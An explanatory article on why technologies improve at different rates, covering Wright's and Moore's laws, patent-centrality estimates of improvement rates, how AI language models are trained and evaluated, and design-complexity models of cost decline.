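# Why some technologies improve faster than others, and where AI capabilities fall

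## Improvement rates and the parts of an AI system

Technologies improve at very different speeds, and many keep roughly the same speed for decades. The usual measure is the improvement rate, which is the yearly change in a technology's performance per unit of cost, mass, volume or another resource. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated a rate for each, ranging from about 2% to about 229% a year. Performance takes 35 years to double at 2% a year, and more than triples every year at 229%, if that is an ordinary percentage.

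Engineers, investors and governments use improvement rates to judge when a new technology will overtake an old one, or what a product will cost when they need it. They also want to know why the rates differ, because a good explanation would help them estimate rates for technologies with short or messy records. AI's record is short, and an AI system combines several technologies that may improve at different speeds.

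### Domains and components

A technology domain consists of all the artifacts that serve one function using one body of knowledge. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses the same definition. Incandescent and LED bulbs both produce light, but they belong to different domains because they draw on different bodies of knowledge. An incandescent bulb heats a wire until it glows, while an LED bulb passes current through a semiconductor.

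Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give measured improvement rates for incandescent bulbs and LEDs. The light that a dollar buys from incandescent bulbs rose by about 4.6% a year from 1883 to 1990. The light from a single LED lamp rose by about 44% a year from 1972 to 2009. Over ten years, those rates would multiply performance by 1.6 and 37, respectively. The rates are not strictly comparable, because one is for light per dollar and the other is for light per lamp, but a gap that wide would probably remain under a common measure.

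A component is a part that a maker can change on its own. The components of an incandescent bulb include the filament, the gas around it, the glass and the screw base. A step in a production process is also a component. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of moving a box across a room, which a factory might first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component often affects how well others work. For example, a hotter filament gives more light but burns out sooner, unless the gas changes as well. The paper attributes differences in improvement rates partly to how far such effects spread through a design.

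### Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law

Two rules describe how technologies improve. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aircraft and related it to the number already built. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, has the form

c = c₀ · y^(−α)

where y is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, c is the cost of the latest unit, c₀ is the cost of the first, and α is a constant that differs between technologies. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), a factor that researchers call the progress ratio. McNerney and colleagues give 0.8 as a typical value, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much. A low progress ratio means fast progress, which is easy to read the wrong way round.

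Each doubling of cumulative production requires more units than the last. With α at 0.32, cumulative production must grow nearly ninefold to halve the cost. A maker of a new product may achieve that in a few years, while a long-established industry might need several decades.

The other rule puts the calendar in place of production. Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on an integrated circuit, which doubled about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates it as an exponential fall in the cost per transistor, a form that carries over to other products. The generalized Moore's law is

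Q = Q₀ · exp(kt)

where Q is performance after t years, Q₀ is performance at the start, and k is a constant particular to each technology domain. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, take k itself as the improvement rate. They measure performance by whatever buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. The exponential form is not peculiar to electronics. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow it as well, with a smaller k.

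Taken literally, the two rules disagree about what drives progress. If an industry stops producing, Wright's law has its costs stay where they are, whereas the generalized Moore's law has them go on falling. Yet in most historical records the rules fit about equally well, for a reason that Sahal worked out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that y = y₀ · exp(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

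c = c₀ · y₀^(−α) · exp(−αgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost over time. Since performance per dollar is the inverse of cost, this is the generalized Moore's law with k = αg.

Suppose cumulative production grows by 30% a year and α is 0.32. The logarithmic growth rate g is ln(1.30), or 0.262. Multiplying by 0.32 gives 0.084, and exp(−0.084) is 0.92, so the cost falls by about 8% a year. Multiplying 0.32 by 30% instead gives 9.6%, which is too high. If growth in cumulative production slows to 10% a year, the cost falls by only about 3% a year.

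Sahal's result fits the data well. Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering between 10 and 39 years. For every technology, they fitted α directly, then calculated it again from the rates at which cost fell and production grew. The two values nearly always agreed. They also tested each rule by forecasting years whose outcomes they already knew. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law, which the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) explains uses annual instead of cumulative production, did worse over short horizons.

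This agreement does little to show which rule is right about causes. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison on 51 products. They found that for Wright's law to forecast better, production would have to grow unevenly, so that experience did not rise in step with time. In their data, production grows fairly smoothly and exponentially, so the two variables carry almost the same information. Lower prices may also cause higher production, since a cheaper product usually sells more. The direction of cause matters little for a business-as-usual forecast, but a great deal for a government deciding whether to subsidise production in the hope of lower costs.

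In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) tested Sahal's relation in 28 domains, using patents and revenue as well as production to measure effort. The relation gave poor estimates in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, although performance there still rose exponentially with time. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run progress through a succession of designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory. That division is sensible, but patents are a rough proxy for units produced, so the poor estimates may be due more to the proxy than to Wright's law.

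### Converting between units

Different authors state the same rate in different units, and the numbers differ widely for fast technologies. The logarithmic rate is the k of the generalized Moore's law. The yearly factor is exp(k), the yearly percentage increase is 100 × (exp(k) − 1), and the doubling time in years is 0.693/k.

| Percentage a year | Factor a year | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time |
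|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ×1.02 | 0.020 | 35 years |
| 10% | ×1.10 | 0.095 | 7.3 years |
| 25% | ×1.25 | 0.223 | 3.1 years |
| 41% | ×1.41 | 0.347 | 24 months |
| 50% | ×1.5 | 0.405 | 20.5 months |
| 100% | ×2 | 0.693 | 12 months |
| 200% | ×3 | 1.099 | 7.6 months |
| 400% | ×5 | 1.609 | 5.2 months |
| 900% | ×10 | 2.303 | 3.6 months |

Below about 10% a year, the percentage and logarithmic rates are close enough to use interchangeably. In Triulzi and Magee's data, for example, the energy batteries store per kilogram has a logarithmic rate of 0.070, which is 7.3% a year. At higher rates, treating one as the other causes real errors. Basnet and Magee put the measured range across domains at 3% to 65% a year, but they define the rate as a slope on a logarithmic scale. Optical telecommunications, with a logarithmic rate of 0.651, improved by 92% a year.

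The 229% at the top of the patent-based range is ambiguous in the same way. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* defines the rate as the exponent k but describes the figures as percentage changes per year. Performance would grow by a factor of 3.3 a year if 229% is a percentage change, but by a factor of almost 10 if it is a logarithmic rate of 2.29.

The same progress also gives different percentages when measured as a fall in cost and as a rise in performance per dollar. A 50% fall in cost is a 100% rise in performance per dollar. In the worked example above, the 8% yearly fall in cost is a rise of nearly 9% in performance per dollar.

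### How developers train, run and test a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units are numbers called weights. Developers start with a network that produces gibberish and use a training algorithm to adjust the weights instead of setting them by hand.

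The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the text's actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more likely. Over trillions of such predictions, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

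In post-training, developers refine the result. They may show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. People can supply the reward by rating answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply it by comparing the answer with the known solution or by running tests.

Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes further calculation for every piece of text it produces. Reasoning systems use more because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's performance therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on each question.

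Developers test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions. Much of this testing happens during development, as developers repeatedly adjust the model and retest it until they are satisfied with its scores.

### Hardware, algorithms, data and evaluation

Hardware covers the chips, memory, networks and data centres that supply compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. Better hardware delivers more compute for the same money or electricity.

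Algorithms are the methods for structuring a network, training it, and using the trained model. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, or makes possible something that no amount of compute had achieved. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on a range of benchmarks.

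The model learns from data, including text that other models have generated. Both the quantity and quality of the data matter, and a larger network generally needs more of it.

Evaluation covers the tests, graders and checking programs that measure whether a model has improved. There is a good case for counting it as a fourth part of the technology, alongside compute, algorithms and data, although Bengio and colleagues name only those three as drivers of progress and treat evaluation as measurement. Developers rely on evaluation to decide which changes to keep, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the checking program supplies the training signal. Poor evaluation can therefore slow progress as well as mismeasure it. For instance, if the benchmark questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory, and developers may keep a change that improved only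 that score.

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, report that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of two to six a year. Only the growth in algorithmic efficiency is an improvement rate, because efficiency measures performance per unit of a resource. A company can multiply its training compute by buying more of the same chips, so the fivefold growth reflects budgets as well as better hardware.

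The parts also affect one another. Reasoning systems came from a change in algorithms, and they increased the demand on hardware for each question a user asks. To find out whether such effects slow AI down, as they seem to in some other technologies, researchers would first measure AI's rate of improvement on a stated metric and compare it with the rates of other technologies measured the same way. They would then explain the differences and test that explanation against the data and against rival causes such as spending. If it passes, they could apply it to AI's hardware, algorithms, data and evaluation to produce a forecast with error bars.

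## Measuring a technology's rate and finding others to compare it with

To measure a technology's improvement rate, an analyst decides what function it serves, picks a metric for how well it performs that function, collects the metric's record-setting values over the years, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope of the line is the logarithmic rate k. Most of the work is finding the data. MIT News reported in 2015 that Christopher Magee, an MIT engineer who co-wrote many of the papers in this field, began in 2003 by working out a suitable metric for each technology and then compiling data for it.

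### Choosing a function and a metric

The function determines which products belong in the series. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) compared sending music over the internet with posting compact discs. Both distribute recorded music, but by different physical means, so each needs its own series. A common metric, albums delivered per dollar, puts the two on one chart.

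For the post, the metric is one divided by the postage on a disc. For the internet, a line that carries one megabit per second delivers 2,592,000 megabits in a 30-day month. If it costs $5 a month, a dollar buys 518,400 megabits. An hour-long album takes up about 2,281 megabits before compression, so a dollar delivers 227 albums, or ten times as many if software compresses the files tenfold. The figure rises when lines get cheaper or compression improves, so an analyst who wanted the rate for the lines alone would leave compression out.

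A good metric divides what the user gets by a resource the user gives up, such as dollars, kilograms or cubic metres. Many published metrics leave out the resource. In Triulzi and Magee's data on 30 technologies, electronic computation is measured in computations per second, wireless telecommunications in kilobits per second, and electricity transmission in watts multiplied by kilometres. A maker can raise any of these by building something bigger and more expensive, so part of the measured rate of improvement may come from larger budgets.

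The metrics for CT and MRI scanners both combine resolution with scanning time, but only the MRI metric also divides by price. The logarithmic rates are 0.367 for CT and 0.475 for MRI, but because the metrics differ, these figures don't show that MRI improved faster.

### Keeping the records and fitting the line

A cheap or specialised product may perform worse than one released years earlier, so Triulzi and Magee keep only the data points that beat every earlier one.

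Suppose a device's output per dollar is 10 at the start, 14 after two years, 12 after three, 22 after five, 20 after six and 41 after eight. The analyst drops 12 and 20 because they were below earlier values. The natural logarithms of the other four are 2.30, 2.64, 3.09 and 3.71, and the least-squares line through them has a slope of 0.174. Output per dollar therefore grows 19% a year, doubling every four years.

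The analyst should also report how far the points scatter around the line. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for. R² is 0.995 in this example, but with only four points, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.136 to 0.212, or about 15% to 24% a year. Over twenty years, the low rate would multiply performance by 15 and the high rate by 70. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the errors as independent, whereas each record has to beat the one before it.

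R² is generally a poor guide to how precisely a rate has been measured, because almost any steadily rising series has a high R². In Triulzi and Magee's data, it ranges from 0.73 for superconductors to 0.99 for fuel cells, but the fuel-cell series has only five points. The number of points, the period they cover and the standard error of the slope are better guides to how reliable the rate is.

### How measurements go wrong

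Some scores have a ceiling, as does the efficiency of an engine or a solar cell. If a program answers 50% of a test's questions correctly, then 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% in successive years, its error rate halves every year, but the logarithmic rate of its score falls from 0.405 to 0.154 and then to 0.069. On a logarithmic chart, the points flatten as they near the limit, so the middle of the series lies above the fitted line and both ends lie below it. An analyst who sees this pattern can switch to the error rate, or to the cost of reaching a fixed score, since either can keep falling by a steady percentage.

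A change of metric partway through a series can look like a change in the rate of improvement. For example, the price of a solar panel is much lower than the price of an installed system, which includes wiring and labour. If an analyst joins a series of panel prices to a series of system prices, a step appears in the year of the join and changes the slope of the fitted line. The analyst can avoid this by finding a few years for which both figures exist and checking that the two series have similar slopes before rescaling one to meet the other.

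Short series are common. Ten of Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies have fewer than ten points, and 3D printing has five, from 1991 to 2006. Refitting the line with one point left out shows how much the rate depends on that point, but it can't show whether the whole period was unusual. The genome-sequencing series, for example, ends in 2004, a few years before a new generation of machines made the cost fall much faster.

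The choice of technologies is the hardest problem to see. Triulzi and Magee used performance data only if the series was long and its source was credible. People tend to keep long records of technologies that continue to sell, and those are mostly technologies that continue to improve. Keeping only the data points that set a new record adds to this bias toward improvement. If a technology's performance per dollar gets worse every year, only its first point is kept, so the method can never produce a negative rate.

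Nuclear power is missing from Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies, probably because of its lack of success. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) relays findings by Doyne Farmer, who studies technological change, and his group that a watt of solar power costs 0.1% of what it did 70 years ago, while nuclear power has become more expensive. That thousandfold fall in the cost of solar is a logarithmic rate of 0.099, close to Triulzi and Magee's figure of 0.095 for solar panels from 1968 to 2009. The absence of stagnant or declining technologies from a collection is a sign that success influenced which ones were included. Analysts can guard against this by listing the technologies they want before they look for data.

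### Two collections of measured rates

The main collection of performance measurements began with 28 technology domains. *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson's doctoral thesis at MIT, compared their rates of improvement, and Magee and colleagues analysed 71 metrics across them in a paper published in a journal in 2016. It is useful to have several metrics for a domain because they can give different rates. For example, a battery may improve quickly per dollar but slowly per kilogram.

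The logarithmic rates in the collection range from 0.031 for electric motors to 0.651 for optical telecommunications. Triulzi and Magee added permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Corn extends the range downwards because its yield per acre improved by only 1.2% a year.

The 30 technologies are nearly all physical devices, and none are drugs, bulk chemicals or software. The data show the best performance engineers had achieved at each date, so an ordinary buyer may have seen slower progress.

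The other large collection is the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which holds yearly costs and production volumes for chemicals, hardware, energy and other technologies. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* draws mostly on this database and lists the original sources of the data, which are earlier academic papers, personal communications and, for solar panels, market research firms. The collection also includes nuclear energy, which became more expensive.

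The collection's weakness is that a cost series treats one unit as equal to another. This is reasonable for a tonne of a standard chemical but less so for a hard disk, because later disks hold more. Where quality rose and nobody adjusted for it, the fall in cost understates the improvement. The collection also includes only technologies that earlier researchers thought worth studying, and it depends on their choices of market, currency and inflation adjustment.

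Technologies chosen for comparison should share a metric and a period as well as a function. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors all store energy, and Triulzi and Magee measure all three by energy per kilogram from the 1970s to the early 2000s. Batteries improved by 7.3% a year, flywheels by 9.4% and capacitors by 16%. These rates are a sound comparison for a new way of storing energy in a vehicle, where weight matters. The rate for solar panels, 10% a year, is measured in watts per dollar, so its closeness to the flywheel rate may be a coincidence.

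### Estimating a rate from patents

Most technologies have no usable series of performance measurements. Patents cover far more technologies, and in 2015 Benson and Magee asked whether features of a domain's patents could replace those measurements. To find a domain's patents, they combined two classification systems. Their milling machine patents, for example, were those in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

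They then compared ten features of the patents with the measured rates of the 28 domains. The features included the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, how many scientific papers they cited, and how recent their sources were. The average number of citations a patent received within three years of publication had the strongest correlation with the measured rates, at 0.76 (R² = 0.58), so it accounts for a little over half of the variation between domains.

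Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016) replaced a faulty table of regressions. In the new table, R² ranges from 0.51 to 0.64, depending on which features are included. The number of patents, a rough measure of effort, had a correlation of only 0.38. A later paper, *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, misquotes the figure of 0.76 as an R², which would make the fit look much better than it was.

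Early citations are a flawed predictor because inventors cite more freely in some fields than in others, and a patent granted last year has had little time to collect citations. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality is a more reliable predictor. Centrality measures how much of the flow of ideas through the patent system passes through a given patent.

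A patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so patents form a network with citations as links. A path is a chain of citations that runs from an old patent through successively newer ones. If four paths lead into a patent and five lead out, 4 × 5 = 20 paths run through it, and its raw centrality is 20. A patent can score highly only if it both draws on a long line of earlier work and leads to much later work.

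Raw counts still favour old patents and fields that cite heavily. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, who used the same method, describe how it removes these effects. A computer shuffles the network's citations 1,000 times, each time preserving the number of citations between every combination of patent class and year. For each patent, it calculates

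z = (c − m) / s

where c is the patent's real centrality, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its centrality in the shuffled networks. It then ranks each patent's z against those of other patents from the same year, which gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the patent is more central than 90% of its contemporaries, after allowing for the citation habits of its field.

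New patents are still hard to score because no later patents have had time to cite them. Triulzi and colleagues instead score the earlier patents that a domain's patents cite, and average those scores to get the domain's centrality, X. This measure is available as soon as a patent appears and does not change afterwards.

The researchers tested predictors by repeatedly splitting the 30 technologies at random into two groups of 15, fitting a regression to one group and using it to predict the other group's improvement rates. They repeated this for each year from 1975 to 2015, using only the patents available by then. Centrality gave the most accurate and stable predictions, and it accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates (a correlation of 0.8).

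It is less clear why centrality is correlated with faster improvement. Domains that cite central patents may benefit more from advances elsewhere, or inventors everywhere may adopt, and therefore cite, whatever is already improving quickly. The correlation is enough for estimating improvement rates, but a policy of speeding up a technology by connecting it to others would work only if the first explanation were true.

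### From centrality to a rate

With all 30 technologies included, the regression is

K = exp(6.217X − 4.974) × exp(σ²/2)

where K is the estimated logarithmic rate. The second factor is a correction. A line fitted to the logarithms of rates gives the middle rate for each level of centrality, and the mean is higher than that because a few technologies improve much faster than the rest. σ is the spread of the rates around the line on the logarithmic scale. In Triulzi and Magee's published estimates the correction adds between about 12% and 17%. With σ at 0.5 it adds 13%.

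For a domain of average centrality, X is 0.5. The exponent is 6.217 × 0.5 − 4.974 = −1.866, and exp(−1.866) is 0.155. The correction raises this to 0.175, or 19% a year.

For a very central domain, with X at 0.9, the exponent is 0.621, exp(0.621) is 1.86, and the correction raises it to 2.11. At that logarithmic rate, performance multiplies by about 8 every year. Between the two examples, centrality rose by a factor of 1.8 and K by a factor of 12.

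Triulzi and Magee list the estimated and measured rates for every technology in the training set. The table below converts some of these rates to ordinary percentages.

| Technology | Metric | Period | Points | Measured, % a year | From patents, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 20 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 11 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
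| Wind turbines | watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 8 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 35 | 10 | 17 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 7 | 34 | 13 |
| Electronic computation | computations per second | 1943–2007 | 19 | 39 | 177 |
| Microprocessors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 12 | 44 | 55 |
| MRI | resolution per unit of time and cost | 1980–2006 | 6 | 61 | 41 |
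| Optical telecommunications | capacity × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 13 | 92 | 45 |

Of the 30 estimates, 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. On the logarithmic scale, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.6, or a factor of 1.8 in either direction. So for a domain with X at 0.5, the rate probably lies between 9% and 32% a year, with about a one-in-three chance that it lies outside that range. The estimates are precise enough to tell a fast technology from a slow one, but rarely precise enough to predict which of two similar technologies will win.

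These errors are also for the technologies used to fit the equation, and errors for others are likely to be larger. In *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), Barry, Triulzi and Magee tested the earlier, 2015 equation on corn, which had not been used to fit it, and compared the estimate with yields from field trials. Corn was later added to the training set for the centrality equation, which fits it worse than any other technology in the set. The estimate is four times the measured rate.

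The patent data and performance measurements do not always cover the same period either. Triulzi and Magee use measurements from after 1976 where they can, because their patent data begin then, but the aircraft series ends in 1975. The regression therefore pairs aircraft patents from 1976 onwards with gains in speed and capacity from the previous half-century.

### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the equation to almost the whole US patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They used the same overlap of classification systems to form 1,757 domains, then calculated each domain's centrality. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that these domains cover 97% of US patents, while the 30 measured technologies cover less than 15%.

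The mean rate is 19% a year, but a few very fast domains pull it up. More than 60% of domains fall below 12.5% and more than 80% fall below 25%, so a technology can be close to the average and still be faster than most. Supply Side Liberal quotes a Wall Street Journal column that gives robotics 18.5% and remarks that this is no more than average, but 18.5% is well above the median.

The 20 fastest-improving domains all involve software, particularly for networks and exchanging information. Simple mechanical devices improve the slowest. In the journal version of the study, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles come last, at 2%. The top rate is 228.8% in the 2020 preprint and 216% in the journal version, where a different domain comes first.

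The preprint doesn't give a rate for machine learning. Its tables cover the largest, fastest and slowest domains, and they don't include the combination of US class 706 and international class G06N, to which many machine-learning patents belong. Rezazadegan and colleagues later estimated rates for separate branches of AI.

The preprint's wording is ambiguous: 228.8% could mean growth by a factor of 3.3 a year or, if it is an exponent, by a factor of 9.9. The calculation supports 9.9, because the regression was fitted to slopes on a logarithmic scale, so its output is an exponent.

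The chip figures also suggest that the published rates are logarithmic. A chart in the MIT News article gives the rate for integrated chips as 36.5%, almost exactly the measured logarithmic rate for microprocessors, 0.363. In the same article, Magee gives the chip rate as 42%, which is close to the ordinary percentage for a doubling every two years, so the article seems to use both units. Anyone who uses the published figures should treat them as logarithmic rates and convert them to ordinary percentages, which raises the mean from 19% a year to 21%.

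### Testing the software rates

Improving by a factor of 9.9 a year for ten years would multiply performance by more than eight billion. It is hard to think of a metric on which a system for exchanging information has improved that much, and there are good reasons to think the regression overstates how fast software improves.

The equation is based on very little data at that end of the scale. A rate of 2.288 requires a centrality of about 0.91, but the most central technologies in the training set are electronic computation, at 0.78, and 3D printing, at 0.68. Above 0.68, the curve therefore depends on a single technology, which it fits badly. It gives electronic computation a logarithmic rate of 1.02, about three times the measured 0.33. If the equation overestimated the top software domain's rate by the same factor, that domain's actual performance would roughly double each year.

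The shape of the curve matters just as much. Triulzi and colleagues assumed that K rises exponentially with centrality. A straight line through the same 30 pairs of centrality and rate also fits quite well, with a correlation of 0.75, and the two mostly give similar answers within the range of the data. But at a centrality of 0.9, the straight line gives a K of 0.61, or 84% improvement a year, while the exponential gives a factor of 8 a year. The exponential works better for the least central technologies, where the straight line goes below zero. The training set has no measurements that show which curve is right for software.

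Direct measurements of software would settle the matter, but they are scarce. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software and clinical medicine. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is one of the few outside checks. It found that better algorithms had contributed gains roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. If hardware improves at 0.33 a year, the measured rate for electronic computation, better algorithms would add between 0.17 and 0.33, and the two together would improve performance by 64% to 93% a year. This favours the straight line over the exponential, but the comparison is loose because Grace's tasks have little in common with the network software at the top of the patent ranking.

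Patents are also a weaker record of software than of machinery. Rezazadegan and colleagues point out that companies release many AI tools as open-source code without patenting them, that the law restricts patents on abstract inventions, and that some central ideas in the field, including the standard method for training neural networks, were never patented. The patent record therefore covers the more industrial side of AI, which may improve at a different rate from the rest.

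A patent-based estimate also lacks a metric. The measured rate for batteries refers to energy per kilogram, so anyone can check it against new batteries. An estimate of 2.288 for a software domain could refer to speed, cost, accuracy or the number of users a system can serve, and each of these might improve at a different rate. Rezazadegan and colleagues found no agreed measure of AI performance, so they had to judge their estimates by whether they seemed reasonable.

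Comparing the estimates with other patent data does not help either. *Digital technologies, technological improvement rates, and innovations "Made in Switzerland"* (Niggli and Rutzer, 2023) examines how the estimated rates relate to breakthrough inventions, which it identifies by counting the citations a patent received. The rates and the citation counts come from the same citation network, so they could agree even if neither had much to do with performance.

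None of this undermines the ranking as a whole. Software probably improves faster than hair removers. Most domains have a centrality within the range of the training set, and their estimates are usable with an error of about a factor of two. Supply Side Liberal suggests testing the estimates directly by choosing some of the 1,757 domains at random and measuring how fast they improve. Such a sample would also avoid the bias towards successful technologies, as long as the researchers chose a metric for each domain before looking at its history and reported the domains that had not improved at all.

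## How design complexity slows improvement

Patents can help rank technologies by how fast they improve, but they offer little guidance to an engineer choosing between two unbuilt designs. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to explain improvement rates from the design itself. They model invention as a series of trials in which someone changes the design and keeps the change only if the result is better. Progress then depends on how often trials succeed, which depends partly on how many other parts of the design each change affects.

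### Searching for one better technique

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, described factory learning as a random search through a fixed population of possible techniques. Suppose these techniques have costs between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each trial picks one technique at random. After t trials, the factory uses the cheapest it has found. The chance that all t techniques cost more than x is (1 − x)^t, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average lowest cost:

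c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

The average cost is 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999, so each tenfold cut requires about ten times as many trials in total.

A rougher derivation by McNerney and colleagues makes the reason clearer. If the current cost is c, a random technique has a probability c of beating it. The techniques that do beat it have costs anywhere between 0 and c, so the average success halves the cost. The expected fall per trial is the probability of success multiplied by its average size:

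dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

Successes stay equally large in percentage terms, but they become rarer. At a cost of 0.1, the next one takes ten trials on average, and at 0.01 it takes a hundred. The solution approaches 2/t, which correctly falls in proportion to 1/t but is twice the true average, because the shortcut replaces the average of the squared cost with the square of the average cost.

If every unit produced counts as one trial, this is Wright's law with α = 1, or a progress ratio of 50%, much faster than the typical 80%. Muth's theory does account for some other features of real cost records. Costs often fall slowly at first, then irregularly, and eventually stop falling, as they must if the population of techniques is fixed and the factory runs out of better ones.

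*The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000) modelled a technology as a recipe, a complete description of a process with many steps, rather than as a single technique. In its simulations of shop-floor learning, changing one step could alter the cost of neighbouring steps. With well-chosen parameters, the simulated costs matched real experience curves. This match is weak support, since a model with six parameters can fit many curves, but the paper brought coupling between steps into the theory.

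### Why coupling makes successes rarer

McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipe model until they could solve it with algebra. Their design has n components, and its cost is the sum of the components' costs. A design structure matrix has one row and one column for each component, and a mark shows that changing the column's component affects the row's component. The number of marks in a column is that component's coupling, d. Every component affects its own cost, so d is at least 1.

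In the simplest version, all components have the same coupling. Each trial has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look down its column to find the components it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep all the new costs if their total is lower than the old total, and otherwise keep none of them.

The last step slows progress because a maker can't keep the part of a change that worked and discard the part that didn't. If each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that one cost is below 0.1 is 1 in 10. The chance that two costs add up to less than 0.1 is 1 in 200, and for three it is 1 in 6,000.

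The model also includes a measure, γ, of how hard it is to improve a component on its own. McNerney and colleagues assume that, for low costs, the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. Halving c therefore halves the chance when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

For a group of d components, the chance of beating a total cost c is proportional to c^(γd). As in Muth's search, each success removes a roughly constant share of the cost. Multiplying the two gives

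dc/dt ∝ −c^(γd) × c = −c^(γd + 1)

and, after many trials,

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

This is Wright's law with trials in place of production and α = 1/(γd). The table shows what coupling does when γ is 1.

| Coupling, d | α | Progress ratio | Increase in total trials for a tenfold cost cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | ×10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 71% | ×100 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | ×1,000 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 84% | ×10,000 |

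The figures in the last column are multiples of the number of trials so far. A maker who has made 1,000 trials would need a million in total at d = 3 and ten million at d = 4.

The typical progress ratio of 80% fits a γd of about 3. The components could have a coupling of 3 and a difficulty of 1, or they could be uncoupled but each very hard to improve. A cost record alone isn't enough to tell which.

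The exponent α does not depend on the number of components. If two designs have the same coupling and difficulty, one with 30 components eventually follows the same slope as one with 10. Extra components only prolong the slow start before the power law sets in. In this theory, a design's complexity therefore depends on how many other components each one affects, rather than on the total number. McNerney and colleagues ran simulations with 10 and 30 components and with couplings of 1 and 4, and the long-run slopes agreed with the formula.

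### Bottlenecks

In a real design, some components affect many others and some affect none. A component can get cheaper through a trial on itself or through a trial on any other component that affects it. Over many trials, the route with the lowest coupling matters most, because trials on it succeed most often. The component whose best route is worst improves the slowest and comes to make up most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues therefore define design complexity as

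d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j)

where j ranges over the components that affect component i, including i itself. With uneven coupling, α becomes 1/(γd*).

Take a design with three components. A affects only itself, B affects A and B, and C affects all three.

| Affected component | Changing A | Changing B | Changing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | yes |
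| Coupling, d | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three components affect A, so its best route has the lowest coupling among them, which is 1. B and C affect B, so its best route has a coupling of 2. Only C affects C, so its best route has a coupling of 3. The largest of these values is d* = 3, so C is the bottleneck.

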